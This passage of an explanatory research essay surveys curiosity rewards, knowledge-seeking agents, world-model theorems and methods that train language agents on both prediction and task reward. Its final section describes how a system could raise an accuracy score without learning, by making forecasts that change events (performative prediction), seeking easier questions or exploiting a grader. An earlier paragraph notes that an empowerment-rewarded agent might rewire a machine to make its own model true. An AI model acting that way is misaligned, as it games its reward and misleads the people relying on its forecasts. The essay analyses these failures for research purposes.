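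The argument fails when there is noise. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (*Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*), Orseau said that his original agent "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduces the Kullback–Leibler agent, which does not count noise as information, and proves that this agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. A reward-maximising agent generally doesn't learn to do this. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), the prior of one such agent, AIXI, guarantees only that the agent learns the value of the policy it follows.

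These results describe what happens eventually, but they don't limit how long it takes. Experiments also can't yet test some hypotheses, such as Aslanides's example that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No computer can run the agent exactly. Leike and Hutter proved that a program can approach a nearly optimal policy through a series of improving guesses, but nobody can tell when the guesses are good enough.

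Aslanides built small approximations of all three agents and tested them in a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. In one test, a tile next to the starting point emitted random symbols. The Square and Shannon agents stopped exploring and watched the tile, while the Kullback–Leibler agent explored as usual.

He also ran the agents without the noisy tile. The maze then had only one source of randomness, a dispenser that worked 75% of the time. The table shows how much of the maze each agent had visited after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs.

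| Agent | Uncertain about every tile separately | Uncertain only about where the dispenser is |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | 98.8% | 77.2% |
| Square | 86.9% | 66.2% |
| Shannon | 72.7% | 65.9% |

In the right-hand column, the agents had nothing left to learn once they found the dispenser. The Kullback–Leibler agent then wandered at random, while the other two stayed to watch the unpredictable payouts. Results in that column had standard deviations of 20 to 30 percentage points between runs, so the averages are rough. Still, the same reward led to nearly complete exploration or much less, depending on which hypotheses the designer had given the agent. Aslanides suspects that the Shannon agent did worst in the left-hand column partly because its reward has no upper limit, which his planning method handled badly.

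### Cheaper curiosity rewards

Calculating information gain requires a probability for every hypothesis, which a large neural network doesn't provide. Designers therefore use substitutes, often called curiosity rewards.

The simplest reward for choosing what to observe is prediction error. The system predicts what will follow its action and earns a reward for being wrong, which leads it towards things it hasn't learned yet. But learning can't remove the entropy part of the log penalty. Even after a system learns that a coin is fair, it still incurs a penalty of 1 bit on each toss, so a reward for prediction error encourages it to keep tossing. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

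The noisy TV is a problem for systems that seek prediction error or entropy, and it can be a problem for systems that seek information gain if they estimate that gain badly. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a classic failure of systems that seek information gain, which is too broad given the behaviour of the Kullback–Leibler agent.

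Ensemble disagreement comes closer to measuring expected information gain. The designer trains several predictors from different starting points and rewards actions whose outcomes they forecast differently. If one predictor has learned the lamp model and another the heat model, their forecasts differ for forcing the lamp on (0.82 against 0.5) but match for the coin. Disagreement is a suitable measure because expected information gain equals the average KL divergence between each hypothesis's forecast and the combined forecast.

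However, an ensemble can disagree only about possibilities that its members represent. Suppose every predictor was trained on hours when nobody touched the lamp, and each takes only the lamp's state as input. The input "lamp on" is the same whether heat or a person switched the lamp on, so every predictor outputs 82% and the reward is zero. The designer would have to add the system's own action to the inputs.

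Learning progress rewards the fall in prediction error over time. It gives no reward for watching a coin whose odds the system already knows, but progress can be slow to detect. Suppose the heat model is true and the system initially forecasts a 66% chance of a stop after it forces the lamp on. Learning the correct 50% lowers its average log penalty by only 0.08 bits, while chance shifts the measured improvement by about 0.48 bits in a typical trial. The average improvement would take about 150 trials to reach twice its standard error, while a Bayesian learner needs only about 20 trials to choose between the two models.

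Yiu and colleagues favour a different reward, called empowerment, which is the mutual information between an agent's actions and their outcomes. An agent earns it when varying an action reliably varies the result. If the lamp model were true, switching the lamp on and off at random would give 0.32 bits about whether the machine stops. Under the heat model, switching the lamp gives none, while heating and cooling the machine gives 0.53 bits. The agent is therefore rewarded for acting on the real cause and gets nothing for watching coin tosses.

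Yiu and colleagues argue that greater empowerment and a more accurate causal model go together. But they note that an agent can gain empowerment by changing the world as well as by understanding it, as engineers did when they connected a pedal to a car's engine. An agent rewarded for empowerment might wire the lamp to the motor so that the lamp stops the machine. It would then have made the lamp model true instead of finding out that it was false.

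### Exploring before the task is known

A designer who doesn't yet know what the system will have to do can use reward-free exploration. The agent first explores without any reward, then receives a reward function and has to plan from the data it has already collected.

The guarantee comes from a bound on how much a model's errors can affect its predictions of total reward. Suppose the probability the learned model assigns to any set of next states is off by at most δ, and each of H steps gives a reward between 0 and 1 points. An error at one step can affect only the rewards of later steps, so the model's prediction of any policy's total reward is off by at most δH(H − 1)/2. The policy that looks best in the model can therefore fall short of the true best by at most twice that amount. With ten steps and a δ of 0.001, the loss is at most 0.09 points out of 10, whatever the task.

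Chi Jin and colleagues proved in 2020 that an agent can explore an environment with S states and A actions well enough to later perform any task there with little loss of reward. The number of practice episodes it needs grows roughly as S²A/ε², where ε is the loss that the designer will accept. For a single task known in advance, the number grows with S instead of S². The agent can ignore states it could hardly ever reach, since they barely affect the reward.

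The theorem assumes a modest number of states and an agent that can see which state it is in. A system that learns from camera images has too many possible states, and the observer without a thermometer can't see which state it is in.

### Language models as experimenters

Language models know a great deal about many subjects, but choosing an experiment also requires knowing which facts are still in doubt. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability in ten simulated environments based on published scientific models. The tasks include locating hidden signal sources, tracking the spread of a disease and working out how dugongs grow. A language model chose experiments one at a time and saw each result. Because the researchers had written the simulations, they could estimate the information gain of each choice and compare it with the best of 100 random experiments.

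Of the six models tested, GPT-4o chose the most informative experiments. Qwen-32B chose less informative experiments but still predicted well in some environments. Telling the models what they were studying often made their predictions worse after ten experiments. Sometimes a model made a strong assumption, such as that a signal faded symmetrically around the centre of the map, and kept it whatever the results showed. Letting GPT-4o write and fit statistical models of the data didn't reliably help, because the ones it wrote tended to be too simple.

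A system benefits from choosing informative experiments only if it learns from the results. To test whether language models do this, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, shuffled the outcomes of experiments on genes and molecules so that the feedback was meaningless. The models performed just as well as before, which suggests that they had been relying on what they already knew. Older statistical methods consistently beat them. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

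Software can also make the choice for the model. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) used a language model's own probabilities to estimate the information gain of each candidate question, then asked the one with the highest estimate. The paper reports substantial gains in Twenty Questions, a game in which a player identifies a hidden item through yes-or-no questions. An ideal question splits the remaining probability in half and yields 1 bit of information. A vague question such as "Is it cute?" may yield almost nothing, because the answer could be yes or no for any animal.

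Estimating the gain before every question is slow, so researchers have trained models to ask good questions directly. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, ASIG. The table shows how often two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model identified the item.

| Model and category | Before training | After ASIG | BED-LLM |
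|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, animals | 7.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| 7B, plants | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| 14B, animals | 35.0% | 39.2% | 26.4% |
| 14B, plants | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.0% |

Training helped the smaller model much more than the larger one. The larger model's gain on plants was no bigger than the variation between runs. BED-LLM was better on plants but made the larger model worse on animals.

ASIG and BED-LLM both evaluate a question using the language model's own beliefs, which may be poor. Kriz and colleagues instead gave the training process a fixed list of possible items and had a larger language model estimate how likely each answer was for each item. They rewarded the reasoning of the model being trained together with the question it led to.

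They also had to decide whether to reward the information a question produced or the information it was expected to produce. For example, suppose the heat model is true, the system forces the lamp on and the machine happens to stop. That result favours the lamp model, so a reward for progress towards the truth would be log₂(0.5/0.66), or −0.40 bits, even though the experiment was a good one. Had the machine kept running, the reward would have been +0.56 bits. Rewarding the expected 0.085 bits instead stops the reward from depending on luck, and Kriz and colleagues found that it improved learning.

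A system that looks only one step ahead can also miss good plans. If the lamp's switch is behind a locked panel, unlocking the panel teaches the system nothing by itself, so the system has no reason to unlock it. Kriz and colleagues therefore added up the expected gains over several turns, and they report that this can help when a good plan begins with an uninformative step. It should also discourage models from ignoring earlier answers, the fault that Gupta and colleagues found, because a model that does so will waste its later questions.

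Kriz and colleagues report that their trained models beat earlier methods on Twenty Questions with much less computation. The models also improved on categories absent from training and on Medi-Q, a test in which a model questions a simulated patient. This is encouraging evidence that asking informative questions is a general skill. However, the reward is exact only for the listed items. In the machine example, someone would have to add the heat model to the list before training could reward a system for testing it.

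### Active inference and the dark room

Active inference is a theory of perception and action, developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which an agent chooses actions to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. This combines information with preferences. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, write it for a planned series of actions u as

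G(u) = risk + ambiguity − novelty

Risk is the KL divergence between the distribution of states the agent expects and the distribution it prefers. Ambiguity is the average entropy of observations once the state and the rules of the environment are known. Novelty is the expected information gain about those rules.

Critics object that an agent that minimises surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen. The usual reply, from Friston and others, is that living things expect food, warmth and company, so an empty room would surprise them. The novelty term also gives them a reason to leave.

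The formula shows how much of this reply depends on preferences. Take the lamp's setting as the state and whether the machine stops as the observation, and suppose the agent likes all states equally. Forcing the lamp on has an ambiguity of 0.840 and a novelty of 0.085, so it contributes 0.755 to G. Waiting for the lamp to light by itself contributes 0.680, and a dark room contributes nothing. The agent would choose the room, and without that option it would still prefer watching to experimenting. A mild preference is enough to change this. The agent will run the experiment if its preferred distribution makes being at the machine with the lamp forced on more than about 1.7 times as probable as being in the room.

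In another common version, the agent's preferences apply to observations instead of states. Expected free energy then has a preference term and an information term, but no separate penalty for noise. An agent that liked all observations equally would turn the lamp on. Whether the dark room is a problem therefore depends partly on which version of the formula the designer uses.

Nuijten and de Vries tested what the information term adds in a simulated maze with two possible goals. Agents earned 1 point for reaching the right goal, lost 1 point for reaching the wrong one, and earned 0.33 points for taking a safe exit. Visiting a cue revealed the right goal, but it took a step and then moved the agent to a random place. Agents without an information term didn't seek the cue. Agents that had the term but planned a fixed sequence of actions couldn't use the cue's information. Only agents that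 sought information and based later actions on it reliably reached the right goal.

Guessing between the goals is worth 0 points on average and taking the exit is worth 0.33, while visiting the cue first makes 1 point achievable. A planner that worked out the full consequences of visiting the cue would go there for the points alone, so the example doesn't show that every agent needs a separate reward for information. An information term helps planners that use approximations and miss the value of visiting the cue.

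### What an experiment costs

Information gain does not account for what an experiment does to the world. Suppose the system could also heat the machine deliberately. The heat model predicts a stop with probability 0.9, while the lamp model, which does not include heat, predicts 0.5. Heating the machine yields 0.147 bits, compared with 0.085 for forcing the lamp on. A system that chose experiments only by information gain would therefore overheat the machine, even at some risk of burning out the motor.

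Benchmarks rarely test whether a model weighs the time, money or damage an experiment involves, because simulated experiments are free and do no harm. Gandhi and colleagues list the lack of resource limits among BoxingGym's shortcomings. A designer could divide each experiment's expected gain by the time or money it takes, but irreversible damage is harder to account for this way.

The same difficulty arises in the theory of exploration with traps, states that an agent can't leave. Aslanides notes that an agent in an uncertain environment that may contain traps can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores boldly enough to fall into one eventually. Similarly, according to an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, even a weak form of optimality requires trying everything once.

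Orseau and colleagues proved that their Kullback–Leibler agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It probably does so because a trap ends learning, and this incentive protects the agent only from traps it already has reason to suspect. The same incentive gives the system a reason to keep the motor working, but only until the system has worked out what makes the motor stop.

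## Combining accuracy with task reward

A factory that buys a system to monitor a machine wants fewer stoppages, and the system's accuracy matters only as a means to that. The designer can reward task results alone or also reward accuracy. Adding a reward for accuracy makes sense only if the task reward doesn't already produce an accurate model.

Some agents can't get good results without an accurate model of the world. Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem applies to agents that cope with changes to their environment. *General agents contain world models*, which they wrote with David Abel and Alexis Bellot, proves a counterpart for agents that cope with new goals. Any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals with many steps must have learned a model of its environment, and anyone who can set it goals and watch its choices can recover that model.

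### Reading a model off an agent's choices

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules. It also assumes that the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a list of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists, and its depth n is the length of the longest list. The failure rate δ is measured relative to the best possible agent. At δ = 0.1, the agent's probability of achieving each goal of depth up to n is at least 90% of the highest possible probability for that goal.

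The recovery method uses either-or goals. Suppose the system can force the lamp on. Its goal is to do so in 100 separate hours and get either at most r stops or more than r, and its first action commits it to one of these results. The lamp has no effect on the machine, so the best the system can do is pick the more likely result. The true probability of a stop is 0.5, so a good agent picks "more than r" when r is below 50 and "at most r" from 50 upwards. An agent with the lamp model expects 82 stops and doesn't switch until r reaches 82. At r = 65, it still picks "more than r", which has a probability of about 0.1%, so its failure rate can't be low.

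To recover the model, an outsider raises r one step at a time, notes where the agent switches and divides by the number of trials. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the recovered value P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.075, which is small enough to easily distinguish 50% from 82%. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. Its error is at most 0.22 at depth 101 and 0.07 at depth 1,001.

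These goals are close to a scoring rule. A reward for one either-or choice tests only whether the agent's probability is above or below r/n. Rewards for the choices at every r together identify the probability, as a strictly proper scoring rule does. A designer who trains on all of them is therefore already scoring the model through the agent's actions. The proof needs only n such goals for each transition, but few ordinary tasks include even those.

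The researchers also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to agents that see only part of their environment. The extension requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that picks between the two results by coin toss does at least half as well as the best agent, yet its choices reveal nothing.

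Cifuentes also found that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. Suppose someone forces the lamp off, and the system must choose between getting a stop in the next hour and getting two hours without one. The true probabilities are 50% and 25%, but the lamp model gives 18% and 67%, so a system with that model would choose the two hours without a stop and halve its chance of success.

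### What a general agent need not know

An agent with only immediate goals needs no such model. It has to know which action is best, but not how likely each result is. The system that announces stops, for example, only has to know that a stop is more likely than not when the lamp is lit. *General agents contain world models* proves that the choices of even an optimal agent may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities if it was trained only for immediate goals.

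The bound can also be too loose to cover rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.01, a depth of 101 and δ = 0.1, it allows an error of 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. The theorem therefore doesn't require the agent to know about a motor fire that happens once in 100 hours.

The exemption most relevant to the lamp example concerns variables that change in the same step. Transition probabilities give the frequency of each combination of lamp and stop after each action, but not whether one causes the other. If the system can only make announcements, the lamp model and the heat model give the same transition probabilities, so an agent with either can achieve every goal equally well. If it can also switch the lamp, a general agent must know that doing so does not end the stops. An agent therefore needs more causal knowledge to cope with new environments than with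 new goals.

Cifuentes points out that an agent need not learn the hidden part of the world if its goals mention only what it observes. For the proof to cover temperature, a system without a thermometer would have to do well at goals such as "wait for a hot hour", judged by someone who can read the temperature. The proof also assumes that there is no penalty for delay, and adding one might make the result false.

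More fundamentally, the theorem describes agents that are already general. It doesn't show that training on task reward will produce such an agent, or how much experience that would take. It can also support training the world model directly, since a general agent has to learn one anyway.

### Models that are right only where the task needs them

Most systems have narrower jobs, and a model can be wrong about a great deal and still serve one of them. In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues made this precise with the idea of value equivalence. The designer chooses a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign values to states. A model is value equivalent to the true environment if, for every state, every chosen policy and every chosen v,

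E_model[r + γv(s′)] = E_true[r + γv(s′)]

Here r is the reward for the next step, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount on later rewards. With more policies and functions, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect one remains.

The machine needs only the first reward, because each hour can count as a separate task. Suppose the task "warn the operator" earns one point for each correct announcement, and the task "decide whether to disconnect the lamp" earns one point for each hour without a stop.

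| Task | Policy | True value | Heat model | Lamp model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the operator | Announce a stop when the lamp is lit | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Warn the operator | Always announce a stop | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Decide whether to disconnect the lamp | Leave it connected | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Decide whether to disconnect the lamp | Disconnect it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Both models are value equivalent for warning the operator, but only the heat model is value equivalent for deciding about the lamp. Value equivalence also requires more than correct decisions. A model that put the chance of a stop at 60% with the lamp lit and 40% with it dark would lead to the right announcements, but it would give that policy a value of 0.60 instead of 0.82.

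Partial models are appealing because they can ignore details such as the dust on the machine's casing. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, for example, learned to predict rewards, values and good moves instead of future screens. But the designer has to choose the tasks in advance, and a designer who lists only warnings will have no reason to reject the lamp model.

### Why a better forecast can give a worse plan

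Around 2020, researchers commonly trained a model to give high probability to the next observed state, then had an agent use it for planning. Nathan Lambert and colleagues found that a model's score on these predictions did not always correlate with good performance on the task, a problem they named objective mismatch.

The lamp example shows how this can happen. Suppose someone unplugs the lamp in one hour out of 100, and two forecasters know when. One uses the lamp model. The other knows the right causes but slightly overestimates the noise, so it predicts 78% and 22% where the true figures are 82% and 18%. It correctly predicts 50% when the lamp is unplugged. The table gives each forecaster's Brier penalty beyond the unavoidable part.

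| Share of hours with the lamp unplugged | Lamp model | Right causes, slightly wrong numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0010 | 0.0016 |
| 2% | 0.0020 | 0.0016 |

At 1%, the lamp model is the better forecaster, yet it would still lead the plant to disconnect the lamp for no benefit. At 2%, the other model is the better forecaster, only because the mix of questions has changed. A perfect model would score best on any mix, but imperfect models can't be ranked by accuracy until someone chooses one. A designer who asks for accuracy "in general" therefore leaves that choice to whatever data happens to be available.

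Some planners also need a model to be smooth. Suppose a cut-out stops the machine whenever it passes 90 degrees, and a planner adjusts the cooling in small steps, guided by how each step changes the predicted risk of a stop. At 95 degrees, an exact model predicts a certain stop even with slightly more cooling, so the planner can't tell which way to adjust. A less accurate model that blurs the threshold would predict a slightly lower risk with more cooling.

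### Learning to predict before learning to act

Designers can combine accuracy with task reward by training a model first on prediction and then on reward. They can also train on both in one run, using a weighted sum of the losses, as Chang and Geng do with epistemic regret. The sum can also include a bonus for information gain.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) tests the staged approach. Its method, RWML, begins with the language model attempting the training tasks. The researchers log each history, action and next state, but not whether the attempt succeeded. To remove most of the easy examples, they train a separate model on a tenth of the log and have it try ten times to predict each next state in the rest. An example that this model nearly always predicts correctly has only a 10% chance of staying in the training set.

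The main model then reasons about what will follow an action and writes out the next state. A further model converts this prediction and the true next state into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The distance between them is

d = 1 − cos(E(predicted state), E(true state))

The model earns a reward of 1 if d is below a set threshold and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning makes the rewarded predictions more likely. The same model then acts in the environment, whereas RLVR-World trained a separate world model.

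The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the ALFWorld benchmark, a text environment with household tasks such as heating food and putting it away. They trained Qwen3-8B on a second benchmark, τ² Bench, in which the model acts as a customer service agent, using software tools and talking to a simulated customer. The scores are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ² Bench |
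|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Copying the next state word for word | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Task reward | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Copying the next state, then task reward | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| RWML, then task reward | 87.9 | 43.7 |

Without any task reward, RWML improved on the untrained model by 19.6 points on ALFWorld and 6.9 on τ² Bench. Training with RWML first and then with task reward scored 6.9 points higher on ALFWorld and 5.7 higher on τ² Bench than training with task reward alone. RWML alone scored about the same as task reward alone on τ² Bench, but lower on ALFWorld.

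On ALFWorld, the combined method raised the score from 79.2 to 90.1 in unfamiliar settings and from 82.1 to 86.7 in familiar ones. The larger gain in unfamiliar settings would be expected if the model had learned rules that carry over. The combined method also beat training on expert demonstrations on ALFWorld, and it nearly matched the best such method on τ² Bench.

A control experiment suggests that learning to predict caused the gains. When the researchers rewarded only the correct output format, with the same data and amount of training, the scores were 15.1 and 32.2, barely above those of the untrained models. The choice of data mattered just as much. Without the filter for easy examples, the ALFWorld score fell to 2.9. The untrained model's actions were invalid 43% of the time, and the environment's replies to them accounted for most of the reward. Using scripted attempts without invalid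 actions prevented most of this drop.

Training the model to reproduce the next state word for word damaged its other abilities much more than RWML did. After training on ALFWorld, its score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 67.2, compared with 74.9 after RWML.

The model may have learned little more than which actions its environment will reject. On ALFWorld, the share of invalid or wasteful actions fell from 59% to 39%, and on τ² Bench the share of invalid tool calls fell from 25% to 9%. Avoiding such actions requires some knowledge of the environment's rules, but much less than understanding causes, such as why a machine stops. The approach also seems to need a capable model to start with, since Qwen2.5-7B gained little from it on τ² Bench.

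Like RLVR-World's rewards, this one scores a single sampled prediction, so it favours always predicting the most likely next state. Using embeddings also risks rewarding the model for predicting the opposite of what happened. "The machine stopped" and "the machine has not stopped" are similar sentences, so the distance between their embeddings could fall below the threshold for earning the reward.

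### Learning both at once

Reinforcement learning on tasks already produces the data needed for prediction, because an observation follows every action. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENVRL*, use these observations by adding two terms to the usual loss:

loss = task loss + λ₁ × state-prediction loss + λ₂ × inverse-dynamics loss

Both losses are log penalties. The state-prediction loss scores the model's prediction of the next observation, and the inverse-dynamics loss scores its prediction of which action led from one observation to the next. The weights on both losses start at 0.2 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.1 for one with 7 billion, then fall smoothly to zero by the end of training.

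*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also changes the prediction loss. Observations contain product codes and random names that no model could predict, and the log penalty pulls hardest on these words. For a word to which the model gives probability p, the log penalty's pull on the model's output is 1 − p. The paper's method, PaW, instead uses the penalty 1 − p, which has a pull of p(1 − p). At p = 0.01, the pull falls from 0.99 to about 0.01. PaW also ignores any word whose probability is already above 20%, and trains only on the observations that follow the model's less certain actions.

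Both groups trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent must buy a product that fits a description. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Study | Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Task reward only | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| | Full method | 77.4 | 67.0 |
| | Constant weights | 74.2 | 62.8 |
| | No state prediction | 71.9 | 66.0 |
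| | No inverse dynamics | 73.5 | 64.5 |
| Lu and colleagues | Task reward only | 70.0 | 60.6 |
| | Full method | 77.9 | 68.6 |
| | Constant weight of 1 | 75.5 | 67.0 |
| | Log penalty | 68.5 | 57.2 |
| | Observations matched to the wrong actions | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| | Random words as observations | 69.8 | 60.8 |

The mismatched and random observations gave little or no gain, so the benefit depends on learning what each action leads to. It was greatest where the model rarely succeeded by chance and so had little task reward to learn from. On WebShop, Llama 3.2-3B succeeded in 4.0% of tasks with task reward alone and 62.2% with PaW, because it learned enough from prediction to start succeeding. PaW needed only about 2% more time per training step.

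However, PaW's loss does not reward accurate probabilities. The penalty, 1 − p, is the gap between forecast and outcome, which encourages exaggeration, and the 20% cut-off removes most of the pressure to improve. Suppose the model gives the machine a 25% chance of stopping when the lamp is on, but the true chance is 82%. The model therefore gives a 75% chance that the machine keeps running. Both forecasts are above 20%, so training never corrects them.

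The log penalty, which is strictly proper, did worse than no prediction at all in PaW's comparison. Wang and colleagues used the log penalty and improved on task reward, so PaW's result doesn't establish that accuracy and success conflict. The results probably differ because of the penalty's weight, which is close to 1 in PaW when the model is failing most of its tasks but never exceeds 0.2 in Wang and colleagues' work. Comparing the two penalties at the same small weight would help to settle this.

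Giving the accuracy term a small weight doesn't always keep it from hurting task performance. Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model What Matters*, tested ECHO, an earlier method that applies the log penalty to the whole next observation with a weight of 0.02. Their agents answered questions by searching Wikipedia. On the harder questions, which required combining several facts, ECHO raised average accuracy from 35.8% to 38.2% for Qwen3-8B but lowered it from 18.9% to 17.7% for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of that drop comes from a net loss of five questions on a test with only 125. ECHO did better than task reward alone on two of the four tests and worse on the other two.

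Ran and colleagues propose training a model to predict only the parts of an observation that matter for its next decision. They split a search result into sentences, replace the whole result with one sentence at a time, and measure how probable the model's actual next response would be. The model learns to predict only the sentences that score well above the average for that result. They also reduce the weight on text the model already predicts well. On the harder questions, this method reached 22.1% with Qwen3-1.7B and 40.5% with Qwen3-8B, ahead of both ECHO and task reward alone.

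This approach applies the argument for partial models and shares its weakness. Suppose an observation at the machine reads "The lamp is lit. The casing is hot." A system with the lamp model responds, "The lamp is lit, so I will announce a stop." The sentence about the lamp makes that response more probable, so training keeps that sentence as a target and may drop the one about the casing. The system would then get less practice at predicting the casing's temperature, the variable that could show it was wrong. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures correlation and suggest using interventions to find the information that affects decisions.

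It is unclear whether larger models gain less. On ALFWorld, adding PaW to reinforcement learning improved results by 7.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters but by 3.0 at 7 billion, and the gain from Wang and colleagues' method fell from 4.6 to 2.8. But Ran and colleagues found that the larger of their two main models gained more on questions.

### Setting the weight

The weight sets how much task reward one bit of accuracy is worth. Suppose learning the heat model takes capacity that would otherwise earn the system 0.01 points an hour. The lamp model has a KL divergence of 0.38 bits in each hour when the lamp is unplugged. If that is one hour in 100, the average is 0.0038 bits an hour, and the heat model gives the better total only if the weight is above about 2.6 points per bit. If the designer unplugs the lamp in one training hour out of 10, a weight of about 0.26 is enough. Changing the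 questions can therefore have the same effect as raising the weight, without adding pressure to predict everything else.

Prediction weights from different studies are hard to compare because the losses are on different scales, and some average over words while others average over whole observations. A designer has to try several values and compare each run with one that has no prediction term. If task success is lower with the term, the weight is probably too high or the targets contain too much noise, as with the log penalty in PaW. If predictions on held-out data are no better than with task reward alone, the weight is too low. If random or mismatched observations give the same gain, the term is helping for a reason other than accuracy.

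Lowering the weight during training has helped, but the usual schedules suit a designer who wants task success. PaW sets it, for each group of attempts, to

λ = 1 − (average reward / highest possible reward)

A system that uses the lamp to announce stops earns 0.82 of the possible points, so the weight on accuracy falls to 0.18 while the system's model of the wiring is still wrong. Wang and colleagues' weights fall to zero whatever the model has learned, and RWML has no prediction reward in its second stage. All three methods reward accuracy less as the system starts to succeed or as training goes on, so spurious success is less likely to be corrected. A designer who wants an accurate model for its own sake could lower the weight only when prediction errors fall, including errors after interventions.

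These studies mostly judge prediction by whether it improves later task success. That is a fair test for someone who wants a better shopping agent, but it misses knowledge that the benchmark's tasks don't use. It also can't show that greater accuracy caused the success, and the results of Che and colleagues cast doubt on that link.

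## How a system can raise its score without learning

A reward for accuracy works only if learning is the easiest way to earn it. A system might instead use its forecasts to change events, get itself easier questions, or find wording that the grader scores too highly.

### Changing the world to fit the forecast

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that a forecast does not affect the event. A public forecast of a bank run breaks this assumption, because depositors who read it may withdraw their money. Changing the probability of an event by predicting it is called performative prediction.

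Suppose the chance of a run is P = 0.2 + 0.5q when the published forecast is q. Only a forecast of 40% is self-consistent, meaning that it matches the chance that results from publishing it. But the expected Brier penalty is

(q − P)² + P(1 − P) = 0.2 + 0.1q

which is lowest at q = 0.

| Published forecast | Real chance of a run | Penalty for error | Penalty for uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
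| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Normally, a forecaster can't reduce the penalty for uncertainty. Here, a false forecast reduces it by more than the error adds to the total penalty. The log score has the same problem in a milder form. The forecast that scores best under it is about 18%, and making that forecast causes the real chance to be 29%.

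Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where the only self-consistent forecast does not earn the best score. A forecast is self-consistent if it matches the event's probability once the forecast has been made. If the way events respond to forecasts varies smoothly and at random, a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never both self-consistent and the highest-scoring.

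In one example, publishing a forecast q that a bank will have a run makes the probability of a run q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9), so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. Under the Brier score, however, a forecast of 100% gets the best expected score, and publishing it makes a run 95% likely. A forecast of 10% would have been accurate and far better for the bank.

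They also limit how large the error can be. Let L be the most that the real chance can move per unit change in the forecast. For an event with two outcomes, the best forecast under the Brier score satisfies

|q − P| ≤ L × |q − 0.5|

For the first bank, L is 0.5, so the limit is 0.25 and the actual error is 0.20. When L is below 1, the best forecast lies within L/(1 − L) × |q − 0.5| of the self-consistent forecast. Here that limit is 0.5, and the actual distance is 0.4. The error cannot exceed L/2, so a designer can ignore the problem when forecasts have little influence.

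### Repairs to the score and to the training

For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a designer who knows L can choose a proper rule that makes the error as small as desired. Their proof uses exponential rules. One rule of this kind, suited to the first bank, pays

e^(50q) × (1.02 − q) if a run happens
e^(50q) × (0.02 − q) if it does not

The best-scoring forecast is then 42%, and the real chance is 41%. But the same small error is penalized about 4,000 times as heavily near 67% as near 50%, so a system trained this way might learn little about chances near 50%. Every rule with such a guarantee provably penalizes errors unevenly, and the imbalance provably grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The rule also still favours some self-consistent forecasts over others. At the second bank, the rule's best-scoring forecast is about 93%, which makes a run 92% likely.

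Even this repair is impossible with three or more outcomes, because no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When influence is weak, the smallest error bound that any rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to L. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the real probabilities.

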